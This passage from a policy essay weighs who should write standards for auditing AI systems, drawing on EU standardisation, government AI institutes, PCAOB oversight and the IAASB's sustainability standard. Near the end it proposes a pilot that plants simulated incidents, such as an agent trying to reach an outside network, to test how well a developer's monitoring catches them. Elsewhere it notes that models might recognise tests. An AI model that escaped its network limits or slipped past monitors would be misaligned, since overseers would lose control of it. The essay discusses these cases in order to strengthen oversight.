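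That pace is not unusual. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim drafts to support their claims of conformity, and clarify when "common specifications" can be used if a standard is late.

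Critics are more worried about who sits on the committee. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), published by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes European AI standard-setting as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that the EU was using standards for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. The objection is serious because choosing a definition of fairness, unlike choosing a screw thread, decides which customers win and lose, as the refund agent's impact ratio showed. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

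Excluding the industry would deprive the committee of the engineers who know best what a developer's logs record and which tests have become too easy for its models. But employers usually pay for the time their staff spend on standards committees, so companies can send more people than consumer groups can. Public money for independent experts would help, as would a rule that developers may comment on pass marks but not vote on them.

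### What the government institutes can contribute

The UK AI Security Institute has the knowledge that the standards committees lack. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it set out a plan to develop best practice with companies first, which could later inform formal technical standards. It explains that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

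The institute couldn't impose them if it wanted to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it has no legal power to see a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew the same conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists access to models, independent verification of safety claims and the power to stop a release among ten gaps in British AI policy. The institute can still write an honest test method, because the method doesn't decide whether a particular company passes, but it would find it harder to set a pass mark that one of its partners was about to miss.

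The American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. That is a good reason for a government body to design tests for weapons-related abilities, since a private auditor couldn't legally know what the most dangerous information is. This work also requires funding, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre.

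The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), another think tank, warns against relying on the centre to fill every gap. It reviewed a proposed federal framework and found no agreed method for evaluating several of the risks the framework covers, including loss of control. Under the proposal, the centre would develop those methods later with the companies it would assess. The companies' help may be unavoidable, but outsiders could at least check the methods before anyone relies on them.

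The two institutes also belong to an international network with members in Africa, Asia, Australia, Europe and North America. The network completed its first guidance on best practice for evaluations in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the members tested models in the same way, a developer wouldn't need separate tests for each country, and an auditor could compare results from different countries.

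### Industry groups and a supervisor like the PCAOB

Industry groups can move fastest. The accord's signatories have promised to work on standards together, and some of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Developers could agree within weeks on a common format for reporting test results. But self-regulation has risks, as American accounting shows. Until 2002, accountants wrote the rules for auditing listed companies through their own association, the AICPA, and reviewed each other's work. After Enron's collapse, Congress gave both tasks to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

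The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects finished audits and punishes firms for bad ones. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Only two of its five board members may be accountants, and a levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work, so it doesn't need to please the firms it inspects. A similar body for AI could register auditors, review the test records behind a sample of their reports, and ban an auditor who had accepted a developer's results without checking them. A levy on developers could pay for it.

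An AI supervisor is the only candidate that could deal with a lenient auditor, but creating one would require a law, and the White House proposal opposes new regulatory bodies. In 2003, the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as interim rules, then revised them over two decades. An AI supervisor would have no such standards to adopt, so creating it first would mostly change who has to draft them.

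Some states have begun to build parts of this arrangement. Transparency Coalition, which lobbied for such laws, describes two California measures in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. A register alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent, but it gives a later supervisor a list of whom to inspect. If each state writes its own rules, though, an auditor may have to satisfy several sets for the same developer.

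No candidate is strong on every count, and those with the most technical knowledge tend to depend most on developers. The obvious solution is to divide the work, as American financial audit does. Legislators would decide how much risk is acceptable, the government institutes would write the test methods, and the accounting boards would write the rules for accepting, carrying out and reporting an engagement. A supervisor could come later. The plan's weakness is coordination, since a pass mark is useless if the institutes' tests can't measure what the legislators chose to limit.

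### How the IAASB wrote a standard for sustainability

The IAASB recently wrote an assurance standard for a new subject, so its experience shows what the accounting boards' part of the work would involve. That standard, ISSA 5000, covers assurance on sustainability reports, in which companies disclose matters such as emissions and working conditions. Most of the dates below come from IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024), but the exact approval date comes from BDO's *IAASB Approves ISSA 5000* and the last date from IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*.

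| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The IAASB asks securities regulators, audit supervisors and others what they need |
| September 2022 | The board approves the project |
| June 2023 | The board approves a draft |
| August to December 2023 | Public consultation, with 143 responses |
| 20 September 2024 | All 18 board members approve the final text |
| November 2024 | Publication |
| 15 December 2026 | General effective date |

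The IAASB took 26 months from approving the project to publishing the standard, and another 25 months passed before its general effective date. If it approved an AI project in January 2027 and kept the same pace, it would publish in March 2029, and the standard would take effect in April 2031. The first compulsory audits in Illinois would come more than a year before publication.

During the consultation, some respondents couldn't tell whether the new standard or the older one on greenhouse gases, ISAE 3410, applied when a sustainability report included emissions figures. The two required different amounts of work for limited assurance, so the same figure might have received more or less checking depending on where the company printed it. The board then clarified which standard applied. An AI standard would face a similar problem with SOC 2, for example over who checks the access controls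 on a chatbot's payment tool.

The IAASB wrote ISSA 5000 for other practitioners as well as accountants. Organisations such as METR could use an AI standard written the same way if they followed suitable rules on ethics and quality management. But an international AI standard wouldn't automatically apply in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. By September 2026, 24 jurisdictions had adopted ISSA 5000 or an equivalent, at least for voluntary engagements, but the United States was still working on it. The AICPA is aligning its own standards with ISSA 5000, while the PCAOB writes its own rules instead of adopting the IAASB's.

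The biggest difference from AI is in the criteria. The Global Reporting Initiative published its first guidelines for sustainability reports in 2000, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol followed in 2001. Under the protocol, the furniture maker counts emissions from its own boilers and vans separately from those of the power station that supplies its electricity. Companies had used such rules for two decades by the time the IAASB approved its project. The IAASB's *Proposed ISSA 5000* could therefore accept any suitable reporting framework as the criteria.

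An AI standard that did the same would leave an auditor with only developers' own frameworks and a few narrow measures to choose from. The sustainability precedent supports writing the rules for the engagement separately from the criteria, but only if there is some prospect of criteria.

### Whether to write the standard early

Those who want to wait argue that nobody yet knows how to measure what matters most. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still notoriously hard to build, and people disagree about the key risks. The Institute for Security and Technology gives an example from cybersecurity, where the United States passed an incident-reporting law in 2022 but in June 2026 still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

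Standards can also keep a bad method in use. In the early 2000s, NIST encouraged mixing character types in passwords and changing them regularly. Many users responded with small changes, such as "Summer1!" to "Summer2!", which a thief could easily guess. NIST, the best-known source of this advice, dropped it in 2017, but the version of the payment card industry's security standard that remained valid until March 2024 still required companies to change passwords every 90 days.

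AI methods may age much faster than password rules. METR found in November 2026 that the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will double about seven times in 26 months, which is how long the IAASB needed for ISSA 5000. A test that seemed demanding at the start could be trivial by the end, or models might recognise it.

Those who want a standard soon have the stronger evidence on the harm done by delay. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more, partly because standards were missing. People who apply for a job through a biased hiring system must wait until December 2027 for protection they should have had in August 2026. In Illinois, audits will begin whether or not a standard is ready. Desai's point about the accord applies there too, since two auditors could do very different amounts of work under the same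 legal duty.

Waiting doesn't prevent weak methods from becoming established either. If there is no standard in 2028, the first auditors, hired by the developers, will invent their own methods. By 2030, those methods may count as "best practices" under the Illinois law because everyone uses them. A committee that starts later will find that companies have already written contracts, built software and trained staff around them.

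Each side is right about some of the standard's clauses. The password example is an argument against making a particular test method compulsory for years. It is not a reason to delay requiring auditors to disclose who pays them, name the exact system they examined, report every test they ran and state what they were not allowed to see. These rules would still be useful if every current test turned out to be worthless. A drafter could put them in the main text now and put the test methods in annexes that lapse after twelve months unless the institutes renew them.

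An expiry date makes results from different years harder to compare. Suppose a model helps with 4% of harmful tasks on the 2028 test, and its successor helps with 7% on a harder 2029 test. The successor may be more dangerous, or the new test may detect more. Auditors could run both tests on both models in the first year, as meteorologists run an old and a new thermometer side by side before replacing the old one. This would make audits more expensive but keep results comparable across years.

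### Which steps block others

The work has a natural order, because some parts of a standard are impossible to write until others exist.

| Step | What has to come first | What it holds up | Can it start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object, the readers and their decision | Nothing | Every other technical step | Yes |
| Set rules on independence and disclosure | Nothing | Trust in any report | Yes |
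| Set rules on sampling, grading and reporting | An object and a claim to test | Audits that a second auditor can repeat | Yes, for things that auditors can count |
| Secure access to models, logs and data | A contract or a law | Conclusions about training or internal use | Yes by contract, but the developer may withdraw it |
| Show that tests measure what they claim to | An object and a defined risk | Pass marks and comparisons between models | Partly; some risks are further along than others |
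| Decide how much risk is acceptable | A defined risk and a decision-maker with the authority to accept it | Any conclusion that a model is safe enough | Yes for insured losses; for catastrophes, only legislators can do it |
| Accredit auditors | Methods and rules to examine them on | Compulsory audits of consistent quality | Trial examinations only |
| Create a supervisor | A law, and rules to enforce | Penalties for careless auditors | Registers only |

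The lack of a decision on acceptable risk delays an AI standard more than anything else, and technical work can't replace that decision. The Commons committee put missing definitions of harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified, and wrote that the decision must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. Aviation authorities accept a tolerable rate of catastrophic failures, but legislators may be uncomfortable doing the same for AI because any limit above zero looks like permission to cause harm. When no limit is stated, a developer that releases a model decides alone how much risk is acceptable.

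The measurement problem and the political decision also partly depend on each other. Legislators can't sensibly limit a model's ability to help with a biological weapon until someone tells them what a test score means. For example, they might learn that in one test, biologists with no special training completed 3 of 10 difficult steps with a model's help and 2 without it. The institutes could start by publishing results in this form, so that legislators could argue about an observable difference instead of the word "safe".

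Drafters can try the steps near the top of the table in 2027, before the Illinois deadline. A cheap first pilot would have two teams audit the refund agent separately, using the same draft and the same 10,000 cases. Suppose one team finds two unauthorised refunds and the other finds eleven. The sampling plan's limit was four, so the agent would pass or fail depending on which team the insurer hired. The disagreement could come only from how the teams read the refund policy or careless checking, so the drafters would know where to look. If both teams found the same two refunds, that part of the draft would be ready for wider use.

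A frontier developer could host a similar pilot for the accord's third layer. With the developer's agreement, a trusted third party would plant 50 simulated incidents, such as an agent trying to reach an outside network, in the records of a test environment. Two audit teams would then judge how well the developer's monitoring worked, without knowing how many incidents there were. If the monitoring caught 30 of the 50 and both teams reported that it "operates effectively", the draft would need a minimum detection rate. If only one team noticed the missed incidents, that would be useful evidence about what auditors have to know.

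The pilots won't produce a pass mark for catastrophic risk by January 2028, and the first auditors in Illinois shouldn't claim to have one. They can conclude whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, if they find those criteria suitable. For everything else, they can use agreed-upon procedures and only list their checks and findings. For example, an auditor might report running a named biology test 500 times with the safeguards on and getting usable help from the model in 12 runs. If the drafters set the format of that list in 2027, readers can at least compare two developers' results when the first reports come out.
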